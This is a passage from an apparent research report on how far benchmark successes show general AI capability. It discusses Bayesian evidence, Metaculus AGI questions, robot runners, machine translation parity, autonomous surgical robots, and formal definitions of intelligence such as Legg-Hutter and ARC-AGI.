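The value of a pass as evidence of general ability depends mostly on how easily a specialised system could have passed. The chance that a general system would pass hardly matters. In the 30% case, even if a general system were certain to pass, a pass would raise the probability that the system is general to only 45%. A task's difficulty for people strengthens the evidence only if the task is also hard for a machine built to do nothing else.

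A failure can be more informative than a pass. In the 30% case, a failure lowers the probability that the system is general from 20% to about 3%, because a general system would rarely fail.

The chance that a specialised system passes a test also depends on how hard people are trying to build such a system. Once a test becomes famous, companies and universities put teams on it, and the machines that make the news are the ones built to pass that test. The rules of chess didn't change between 1958 and 1998, but a reasonable person could have put the chance of a purely specialised chess champion close to zero in 1958, and anyone would have put it close to one by 1998.

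People are also bad at estimating this chance in advance, because they tend to judge by the methods of the day. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, just as deep learning was making that assumption obsolete. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

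Erdil suggests looking instead at tasks where machines have plenty of data and people have no especially efficient method. Evolution has had a very long time to improve our vision and movement but very little to improve our scientific reasoning, so he expects science to be more exposed to automation than most people think. (The observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, is called *Moravec's paradox*.) If he is right, the tests that seem to demand the most intelligence, such as chess and competition mathematics, may be among those more likely to have shortcuts.

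### Bundles of tasks

The usual solution is to require success at several different tasks, because a specialised system may pass one but should fail the rest. Marvin Minsky did this informally in 1970 when he predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The same article describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Steve Wozniak of Apple, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. This is formally a single task, but every kitchen is different, so memorising one helps little. The ARC-AGI puzzles use novelty in a similar way.

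Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, hosts the two bundles that people quote most. The easier one comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and its conditions are:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text-only conversation;
- score at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by understanding the situation;
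- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in the training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The harder set of tasks is for "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, lists four requirements. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges can also send images and audio files. Given suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, with no subject below 75%. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level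 programming problems at the first attempt.

Both Metaculus questions require one unified system. The easier question, earlier titled *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, rules out a collection of sub-systems that each specialise in one of the tasks. HLMI has no such rule, so on this point the Metaculus questions are closer to what people mean by "general". A question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases.

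The median forecasts have moved in opposite directions. The first row comes from a copy of the Metaculus page for the easier question, the second from Anthony's page two months later, and the last from Metaculus' list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
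| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Over eleven months, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later, while AI improved quickly on almost every test. The reason may be that some of the milestone's conditions are hard to meet formally. A company that trains its models on much of the internet can't easily promise that they have seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and it has little reason to enter a contest like the Loebner Prize. This explanation seems likelier than a loss of confidence in AI, since forecasters brought the date for a harder milestone forward over roughly the same period. If it is right, the date partly reflects whether anyone will try to meet the conditions.

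A general system is more likely to fail a bundle of tests than any single test in it. If it passes each of four tests 90% of the time, independently, it passes all four only 66% of the time. But passing all four is much stronger evidence of general ability than passing one. If a specialised system passes each test 30% of the time, also independently, it passes all four less than 1% of the time. Success on the whole bundle would then raise the probability that a system is general from 20% to about 95%.

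This result depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose a pass on one test has raised the probability that a system has general ability to 43%. If a second test is unrelated, so that a specialised system still has only a 30% chance of passing, another pass raises the probability to 69%. If the second test is so similar that a specialised system that passed the first has an 80% chance of passing it too, another pass raises the probability only to 46%. If one trick always passes both tests, the second pass adds no evidence, and further tests that the same trick passes don't add much either.

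By this standard, the Metaculus bundles contain fewer independent tests than they list. Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, the exam in dozens of subjects and the programming problems are all short written questions with answers that a computer can check, so a method that works for one has a good chance of working for the others. Success at *Montezuma's Revenge* or at building the model car would add more evidence of general ability. Passing everything except the car is therefore weaker evidence than three passes out of four would suggest.

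*Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that any suite of tasks defines only one more specific task, scoring well on that suite. No definition can guarantee a link between that score and performance elsewhere, which is an empirical matter. This is correct, so the Metaculus criteria can't serve as a definition of general capability. The objection is weaker against using them as evidence, which doesn't need a guarantee. But it applies in full to that use too once developers start to train on the suite, because specialised systems can then do well on it, as they did at chess.

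Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* give a 76% chance that the system that resolves the harder question won't be general enough to count as AGI. The market is tiny and its creator will settle it by personal impression, so the number deserves little weight. The market is more useful for its creator's worry that a rigid model might pass every item even if it could never develop a new capability for itself.

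### A robot faster than any runner

One of the surveys' 39 tasks is for a two-legged robot to outrun the world's fastest people over 5 km of city streets. The task is an awkward test of all this because it seems to require a whole body moving through the real world. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave it at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots took part in a half marathon in Beijing, and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The fastest needed 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, when the human record was about 57 minutes (Associated Press, 2026, *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has*). That pace works out at 11:57 for 5 km, faster than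 the 12:35 Joshua Cheptegei ran to set a world record on the track in 2020.

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, robots also ran the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres faster than any man has, finishing the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports. Robots now hold better times than humans at some distances shorter than five kilometres and some longer.

Whether robots have reached the milestone depends on how literally one reads it. No robot seems to have raced the best human runners over 5 km of city streets. The robots in Beijing raced each other on a separate course beside the human race. But the survey counts a task as done when a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, and a company that has covered 21 km at that pace could surely manage 5 km. The task therefore almost certainly met that definition for much of 2025, even though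 the winner of that year's race was far too slow.

The robot's winning time doesn't show that it has a champion runner's other abilities, such as good balance, sharp eyes and the sense to avoid a pram. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) describes a course that engineers had mapped and rehearsed, with support crews following the robots. People steered most of the entries by remote control, and only 38% ran autonomously. The winning time came from an autonomous robot, but Honor's machine also crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright.

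The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the magazine that watching a machine do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". He would have been impressed by a robot that ran safely in a crowd. Alan Fern, who helped to build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran 5 km outdoors in 2021, says the Beijing robots have "specialized autonomy". He thinks the interesting experiment would have been to put one in a place it had never seen and have it cross a busy market.

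Honor also designed the machine for running, giving it long legs and liquid cooling. The fastest robots in the race had powerful hips, light shins and small arms that mainly help with balance. Such a body suits running but is bad for almost everything else. Yanran Ding, another roboticist, says people wrongly assume that outrunning a human over a half marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry. Roboticists made a similar complaint after the August sprints. They regard sprinting as the easy part of the problem, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026).

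So the race belongs near the top row of the Bayes table, or above it, because specialised robots can pass and no other kind has. The item allows this because it sets an extreme standard for speed but none for the things that would make a street difficult, such as other people, an unknown route or bad weather. In November 2026 a different humanoid started an ultramarathon in Antarctica and stopped after about 3 km when its battery died in the cold, according to Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026). That robot was 80 cm tall, much smaller than Honor's, so this isn't a test of Honor's design, but it shows how much a robot's running can depend on conditions that hardly matter to a trained person in a warm jacket.

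### Moving the goalposts

Critics could object to dismissing the race in this way, since chess was the mark of intelligence until a computer won, and now outrunning every human alive doesn't count either. They call this the *AI effect*, the habit of no longer regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. A common summary, known as Tesler's theorem, is that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet".

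Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from late 2025, makes a good case for the claim in its title. Someone from 1995 who met today's chatbots would probably call them humanlike or better. Yet hardly anyone noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, though the test had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence for decades. The article cites Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines achieve it, to keep something for themselves, as he had done himself over chess.

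Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess. He had believed that no specialised program could become champion, and then he saw one come close. Anyone applying Bayes' rule who had put P(pass | specialised), the probability that a specialised program would pass the test, near zero had to raise it after Deep Blue. The result was strong evidence that chess was a poor test of general ability, but almost no evidence that Deep Blue had such ability. It would have been silly to keep treating chess as the mark of intelligence just to stay consistent with what he had said in 1979.

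Someone who has decided that machines can't be intelligent can call every test a machine passes a bad test. Some signs help distinguish a real flaw in the test from an excuse. With Deep Blue, critics could name the shortcut (a vast search on special chips) and point to other things the machine couldn't do. They could have checked both without knowing who won. Someone who objects only that "it's just computation" hasn't named a shortcut, and the same objection would apply to a machine that could do everything.

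It also helps to state in advance what would count as general ability, as the Metaculus questions do, even though a fixed test may turn out to be a poor one. Contracts can depend on this choice. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence, and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's decision. Neither company could rely on the panel if it could rewrite its criteria after seeing the system. But with fixed criteria, the panel would have to accept a system that met them through a shortcut they had failed to rule out.

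The complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts is strongest when a single system passes many tests. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Honor's runner each passed one, and a critic can consistently reject all three tests because each machine was useless at the other two. Chatbots are harder to dismiss this way. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and it could also write code and discuss science. Much of that may come from one trick with written text, in which case the tests partly measure the same ability, and passing them all is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. A critic who thinks so should be able to name in advance a test on which the trick would fail.

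## Translation and surgery as thresholds

In 1960, to support his view that translation requires knowledge of the world, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel picked a six-word English sentence as a test and claimed that no program would ever work out what it meant. Translation is the first activity in the 2016 survey's much-quoted list of dates, and surgery is the last. AI has crossed the first threshold on most readings and is a long way from the second. What either crossing would show about general capability depends on the exact wording of the survey's questions and on what kind of machine reaches the threshold.

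### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's sentence, "The box was in the pen," comes from a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or a small enclosure where a child plays. Many languages have no single word for both, so a translator has to choose. English speakers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies that fact.

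Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine the facts it lacks and called the idea "utterly chimerical". The machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and the facts people can bring to a text are practically endless. He concluded that fully automatic translation at the standard of a qualified translator was out of reach.

His argument has two parts: translators need facts about the world, and no machine can have enough of them. The second part has aged badly. Language models pick up an enormous number of facts from the text they train on, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them, and today's chatbots have no trouble with John's toy box. (They have also had every chance to read about it, since the example has been in textbooks for decades.)

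The first part is harder to settle. A program could translate "pen" as a playpen only because the word "toy" appears nearby, without knowing anything about sizes. If John had been looking for his ink, "pen" would mean the writing tool, and a program that relied on a few nearby words might miss the change. One correct translation is therefore little evidence that a system has the relevant knowledge. A good record over many such variations would show that it has some of that knowledge, or something that serves the same purpose.

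### What the survey asked about translation

According to the 2016 abstract, researchers expect AI to outperform humans at "translating languages" by 2024, but the survey question behind that date set a much lower bar. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would translate about as well as someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The pooled forecast of the 42 respondents gave a 50% chance of this within eight years.

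The headline thus sets a higher threshold than the item, because it replaces an untrained bilingual with humans in general and "about as good" with "better". Most readers probably picture a professional translator, but the person in the item is more like a bilingual accountant who occasionally translates an email into German for colleagues.

The same survey had two harder translation items. One was to translate text from a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts could, using only a single document in both languages. Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this within 16.6 years, or by around 2033. The other was to translate speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films, which they forecast would take ten years. The 2016 survey therefore produced three dates for translation, and the abstract gave the earliest.

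Even the easy version was hard to score. In February 2023, two people checking the forecasts disagreed about it. One counted it as achieved after a few quick tries with ChatGPT, while the other did not, partly because three bilingual friends, two of them with no training in translation, thought they were still better than AI at translating web pages. An Italian speaker who joined the discussion said that AI usually translated better than he did between English and Italian but struggled with idioms. All of this evidence is anecdotal. Formal evaluations help only indirectly, because they tend to compare machines with professionals, whose work is well above the standard in the item.

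### Parity with professionals

In March 2018 Microsoft claimed to have met the higher standard. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018), bilingual raters scored translations of news stories one sentence at a time. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the raters' scores for a system and for professional translators, and its best system met that definition. Microsoft also released the translations so that other researchers could check the result.

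Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare machine and human translations. The raters had no clear preference when they judged single sentences for accuracy, but they preferred the human versions when they compared whole documents. A rater who sees sentences in isolation can't notice, for example, that a company's name changes from one sentence to the next.

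*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found a problem with the source text too. About half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English and were translated into Chinese to build the test set. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional raters also saw a wider gap between the two than amateurs did.

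The 2018 claim of parity therefore failed, but against a stricter standard than the survey item set. Only professionals reading whole documents could reliably tell the system's translations from a professional's, so the system may well have already matched the accountant, at least for Chinese news.

Later evaluations have adopted these corrections. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest on fresh texts. *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, reports the 2024 round. Professional annotators marked the errors in each translation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose chatbot model from Anthropic, came out best in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers deliberately chose harder texts for 2025 and called their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a general-purpose model,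 was in the leading group for most of the language pairs that people judged.

AI seems to have safely met the survey item for translation between widely used languages, at roughly the date researchers gave. Two kinds of translation remain less certain.

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, 2025) compared published human translations with the output of nine systems in four language pairs. The published translations were consistently better, and those by language models were more literal and less varied. The models are old by now, so the gap may have narrowed. The findings about the raters are more lasting. When students used the standard scheme for marking errors, they judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than the machine ones. When raters instead picked the best and worst versions, they identified the human translation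 80% to 100% of the time. Using only the error-marking scheme could easily have led to another claim that machines had matched human translators.

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with little written text, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Language models could translate it to some extent after researchers gave them a grammar book, a task quite close to the survey's item about a newly discovered language. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all of the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of the grammar. A human linguist would surely use both, so the models are still some way from doing the work of a team of experts.

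### When the best translator is not a translation system

Microsoft's 2018 system only translated Chinese into English. The best translation systems of 2024 and 2025 can also write code, discuss tax law and explain jokes, and translation was not their main purpose. This may support Bar-Hillel's view that good translation needs wide knowledge, since these systems were trained on a very broad range of material.

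This is evidence that breadth helps with translation. Knowledge of what a contract is for helps a model choose the right words for one, and the ability to process a long document as a whole helps it keep names consistent. But the 2018 system is a counterexample to the claim that translation requires general capability, at least at the level the survey asked about. If a machine with no other skill can come close to professionals on news, a specialised system has a high chance of meeting the survey item. A pass then belongs near the 80% row of the earlier Bayes table, where it hardly changes the probability that a system is general.

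Dedicated translation models haven't disappeared. Tencent's Hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model, ranked first on automatic scores for nearly every language pair in the 2025 contest, although these scores are a poor guide when developers can tune their systems to them. Such a model begins as a general language model and is then trained for translation, so it is partly general and partly specialized.

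### From clipping a duct to being a surgeon

The surveys covered translation as a task but surgery as an occupation. They had no question about when a robot would remove an appendix about as well as a junior trainee, or when the occupation of translator would be fully automatable. Some of the gap between the forecasts of 2024 for translation and 2053 for surgery therefore comes from comparing an easy version of a task with a whole job.

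Surgical work has at least three levels. A *procedure* here means a specific manual task, such as clipping a duct or closing a cut. An *operation* is a series of procedures, together with the decisions about when to go on to the next one and when to change the plan. The *occupation* covers many different operations and a great deal of work outside the operating theatre.

Keyhole removal of a gallbladder shows how the first two differ. In the standard workflow described in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), the surgeon first pulls the gallbladder into position and clears the tissue around its duct and artery. The surgeon then identifies both structures and checks the "critical view of safety", a clear view of what is about to be cut. After that check, the surgeon clips and divides the duct and artery, then frees the gallbladder from the liver. A robot that places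 the clips perfectly has done only one procedure within this workflow.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers usually describe surgical robots by how much they do without a person. The review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* attributes a six-level scale to Yang and colleagues. The level names below follow *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, and the descriptions of levels 1 to 5 follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

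| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Adds dexterity while the surgeon keeps complete control |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Carries out particular subtasks under supervision |
| 3 | Supervised (or conditional) autonomy | Performs entire tasks while a surgeon watches and can step in |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | Completes whole procedures with minimal human intervention |
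| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement |

Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery is at the bottom of this scale. A surgeon using the da Vinci, the most common system, controls every movement of the instruments from a console. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) devised a version of the scale to classify every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. On that version, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of cleared robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3.

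The numbered labels are less firm than they look. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* argues that some machines have been working at level 4 for years. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone to a plan that the surgeon has approved, and radiosurgery machines deliver a planned dose to a target in the brain.

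These machines can act alone because the surgeon sets the plan beforehand and the bone, or the eye once it is docked to the machine, stays in the planned position. Soft tissue in the abdomen doesn't, because it stretches, bleeds and moves with each breath.

The scale also measures a robot's independence but not the range of operations it can perform. A laser that performed one kind of eye operation with nobody in the room would reach level 5 and still be as narrow as Deep Blue. Moving up the levels is important for patients and regulators, but it doesn't bring a robot closer to general capability unless its range of operations grows too.

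### Eight gallbladders

The best-known attempt to handle soft tissue with a learned system is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025), in which a da Vinci robot learned to do the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. The 17 steps include grabbing the gallbladder, placing clips on the duct and the artery, and cutting between them.

The system has two models. Every three seconds, the upper one processes the five latest images from the camera inside the body and outputs the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, outputs a correction instead, such as an instruction to move the right arm. The lower model uses the instruction and the camera images to produce roughly the next two seconds of movement.

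Both models learned by imitating people. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes about 17 hours of recordings on tissue from 34 pigs, divided into roughly 16,000 labelled sequences. (The *SRT-H* (2025) project website gives about 18,000 demonstrations.) In some recordings, the person at the controls deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then demonstrated how to recover.

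Recovery is important because errors accumulate. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct itself, it completes all 17 steps with probability

P(all 17 steps) = p¹⁷

If a task takes 17 steps and a robot has an independent 99% chance of completing each one, it has an 84% chance of completing them all without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance is only 42%. A robot that notices a bad grasp and tries again can succeed more often, as long as none of its mistakes does lasting damage.

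Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight gallbladders that it hadn't seen in training, and it completed the sequence on all eight. That is impressive, but the sample is small. A robot that succeeds 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly and covered less distance, but took nearly 41% longer. The instruments used in that comparison didn't clip or cut anything, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue.

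All the organs came from dead pigs, so there was no bleeding or breathing, although the team used red dye to imitate blood. People loaded new clips and swapped the tools while the robot waited. The robot also depended on cameras on its wrists, which ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* describes as too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery.

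That article's title overstates the result, as happened with the translation item. The robot did one part of an operation, on an organ outside the body, with people changing its tools, but the title describes this as a full operation with no help. The abstract of *SRT-H* claims only "step-level autonomy".

### Four live rabbits

Robots have operated on living animals too. According to *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on knee surgery, an earlier system called STAR stitched soft tissue in live animals under supervision, more consistently than human surgeons. STAR relied on hand-built planning and markers on the tissue. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, have since used a learned system to operate on live rabbits, including cutting with an electric current.

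Yee and colleagues fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing an appendix from four rabbits, a little over two hours of recordings. They trained a model on these and used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. In three of these rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and made the cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments between steps. The runs took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped an arm at the handover, before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently well a week later.

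The surgeon still positioned the instruments, could take back control at any moment, and told the robot by keypress which of the four phases it was in. Yee and colleagues had wanted the robot to recognise the phase from the video, but its predictions agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four phases would. The robot could carry out each movement but couldn't tell how far the operation had got, so they don't claim full autonomy.

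*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* describes humanoid robots removing the gallbladders of live pigs. People were presumably steering the robots, since the paper reports "active console times", and the team placed the clips with ordinary keyhole instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot. As on the running track, the robots' human shape is not a sign of general skill.

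### Little carries over so far

Broad models beat specialised ones in translation, but one did not in a surgical simulation run by Yee and colleagues. They fine-tuned GR00T-H, a medical robotics model trained on a large mixed collection of data, and compared it with their own specialised designs. The best of these lifted the tissue, reached the right place and closed its jaws on it in 81% of 16 attempts, while GR00T-H never did. The gap is very large, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because the winning design was told the correct phase of the operation and GR00T-H wasn't. The appendix was also simulated, so the test doesn't show how either model would perform on a real one.

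With only a quarter of the live-rabbit recordings to learn from, a model that had first trained on dead rabbits made smaller errors than one that had not. With all the recordings, the earlier training gave practically no benefit, even though the operation, the species and the type of instrument were much the same.

Surgical robots have barely begun to transfer what they can do from one operation to another. *ArthroCut* describes most earlier work on autonomy as task-specific, with little that carries over to cutting bone. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* moved a robotic assistant from one keyhole operation to a gallbladder removal simulated on a physical model, with a human surgeon in the lead. Removing tumours is harder still. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) calls it largely unexplored, and notes that one earlier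 system cut a tumour margin in tissue that contained no tumour. It adds that autonomous surgery in general "remains largely confined to academic research".

Jeff Jopling, a surgeon who worked on *SRT-H*, expects progress to be modular. In Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, he compares it to the way trainees master different parts of an operation at different rates. The comparison fits the order in which skills are acquired, but it misleads about what each success shows. A trainee who has learned to clip a duct has also learned to handle tissue and read the camera image, and will pick up the next operation faster. The robots have so far shown little of this transfer from one task to another.

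### The rest of the job

Even if robots could do every procedure in the textbook, someone would still have to take the history of a patient with pain under the ribs, examine her, order scans and recognize that the gallstones they show may not be causing the pain. Someone would also have to weigh an operation against waiting, given her weak heart and her own wishes, and explain the risks so that she can agree or refuse. If her anatomy is unusual or the bleeding won't stop, the surgeon may have to abandon the keyhole approach and open the abdomen. Surgeons also visit wards, catch complications overnight, teach trainees and debate difficult cases with colleagues.

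Much of this is talking, reading and deciding, which is closer to what language models do than to what surgical robots do. Nearly all of it counts as part of the occupation under the survey's definition. A robot that takes 41% longer while people hand it tools is also some way from meeting the definition's condition on cost.

AI researchers seem to regard medicine as hard to automate, though not uniquely so. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 56 answers fell under healthcare practice and 91 under computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Forecasts for surgeons were nevertheless earlier than in 2022, by about six years among respondents who gave dates.

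### Whole at once, or piece by piece

General models reached the translation threshold almost as a side effect of learning from text. Companies did not have to work on each language separately, because a model that improves at language improves at most translation at the same time. In surgery, by contrast, each advance so far has covered only one operation, or part of one, and has needed its own recordings and often its own hardware.

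Surgery could continue to be automated operation by operation for a long time. One machine would remove gallbladders and another would replace knees, each as specialized as an eye-surgery laser, until surgeons performed few operations themselves. These machines would help patients, but each would be evidence only of skill at its own operation. A language model might meanwhile take over the clinic work and paperwork. As with HLMI, such a collection of systems could meet the survey's definition even if no single system could do all of a surgeon's work.

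A collection of specialised robots would still need something to choose the operation, notice when a plan had stopped fitting the patient, and decide what to do when none of the robots suited the case. If a machine did this reliably for whatever patients arrived, that would be much better evidence of general capability than a perfect record on gallbladder operations, because nobody could have rehearsed every case.

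The lack of robot surgeons is weak evidence of how general today's language models are, because a system without suitable hands would fail at surgery however well it reasoned. A forecast of 2053 for robot surgeons may reflect expectations about instruments, recordings of operations and the price of robots as much as expectations about intelligence.

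## What separates narrow from general capability

In this report, general capability means doing well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A system can do well on many tasks and still fail at unfamiliar ones. Suppose a company lists 5,000 tasks, from reading contracts to playing chess, and trains a system until it passes them all. The staff then spend a week trying to teach it a card game that isn't on the list. They explain the rules, play a hundred rounds and correct its mistakes, but its play doesn't improve.

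We can call this system the crammer. It can do more than any person, so "narrow" seems the wrong word for it, but it can't do what most ten-year-olds can do in an afternoon. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of general intelligence, which classify the crammer differently.

### Reward across every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, starts from definitions by psychologists and condenses them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter's formula for the agent's intelligence is

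Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
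- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

Deep Blue scores close to zero on this measure because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that records which action paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The crammer would also do badly, because contracts and chess are too complicated to add much to the sum, and it can't learn from its rewards in the very simple games that dominate the sum.

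The formula can't give any system an exact score, since no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) built a rough version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and used it to compare simple learning programs. How people would score is unclear, but Legg and Hutter suspect that we might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

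Critics object to the weights, which rest on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this weighting of them. Legg and Hutter argue that ordinary intelligence tests already reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth.

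A preference for simplicity describes well how people mark number puzzles, but it gives no reason to think that the tasks we want machines to do are simple. A formula that weights tasks by simplicity gives a hospital ward almost no weight compared with a two-button game. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the length of the program that describes each task, and changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher.

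### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it as much as they like through *priors* (knowledge they build into a system) or experience (the data they train it on). With enough of either, they can produce a system that does very well on any number of tasks but fails on a new one.

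Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The crammer does not meet this definition, because the company supplied all 5,000 of its skills.

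Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this efficiency with tasks that nobody could have practised. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, argues that developers have since found a way to train models for these puzzles too, whether or not they meant to. They can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, matched numbers to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

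The third version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the only controls are a few keys and a click. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

According to the paper, humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that people have solved each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. A typical person may well not finish every game.

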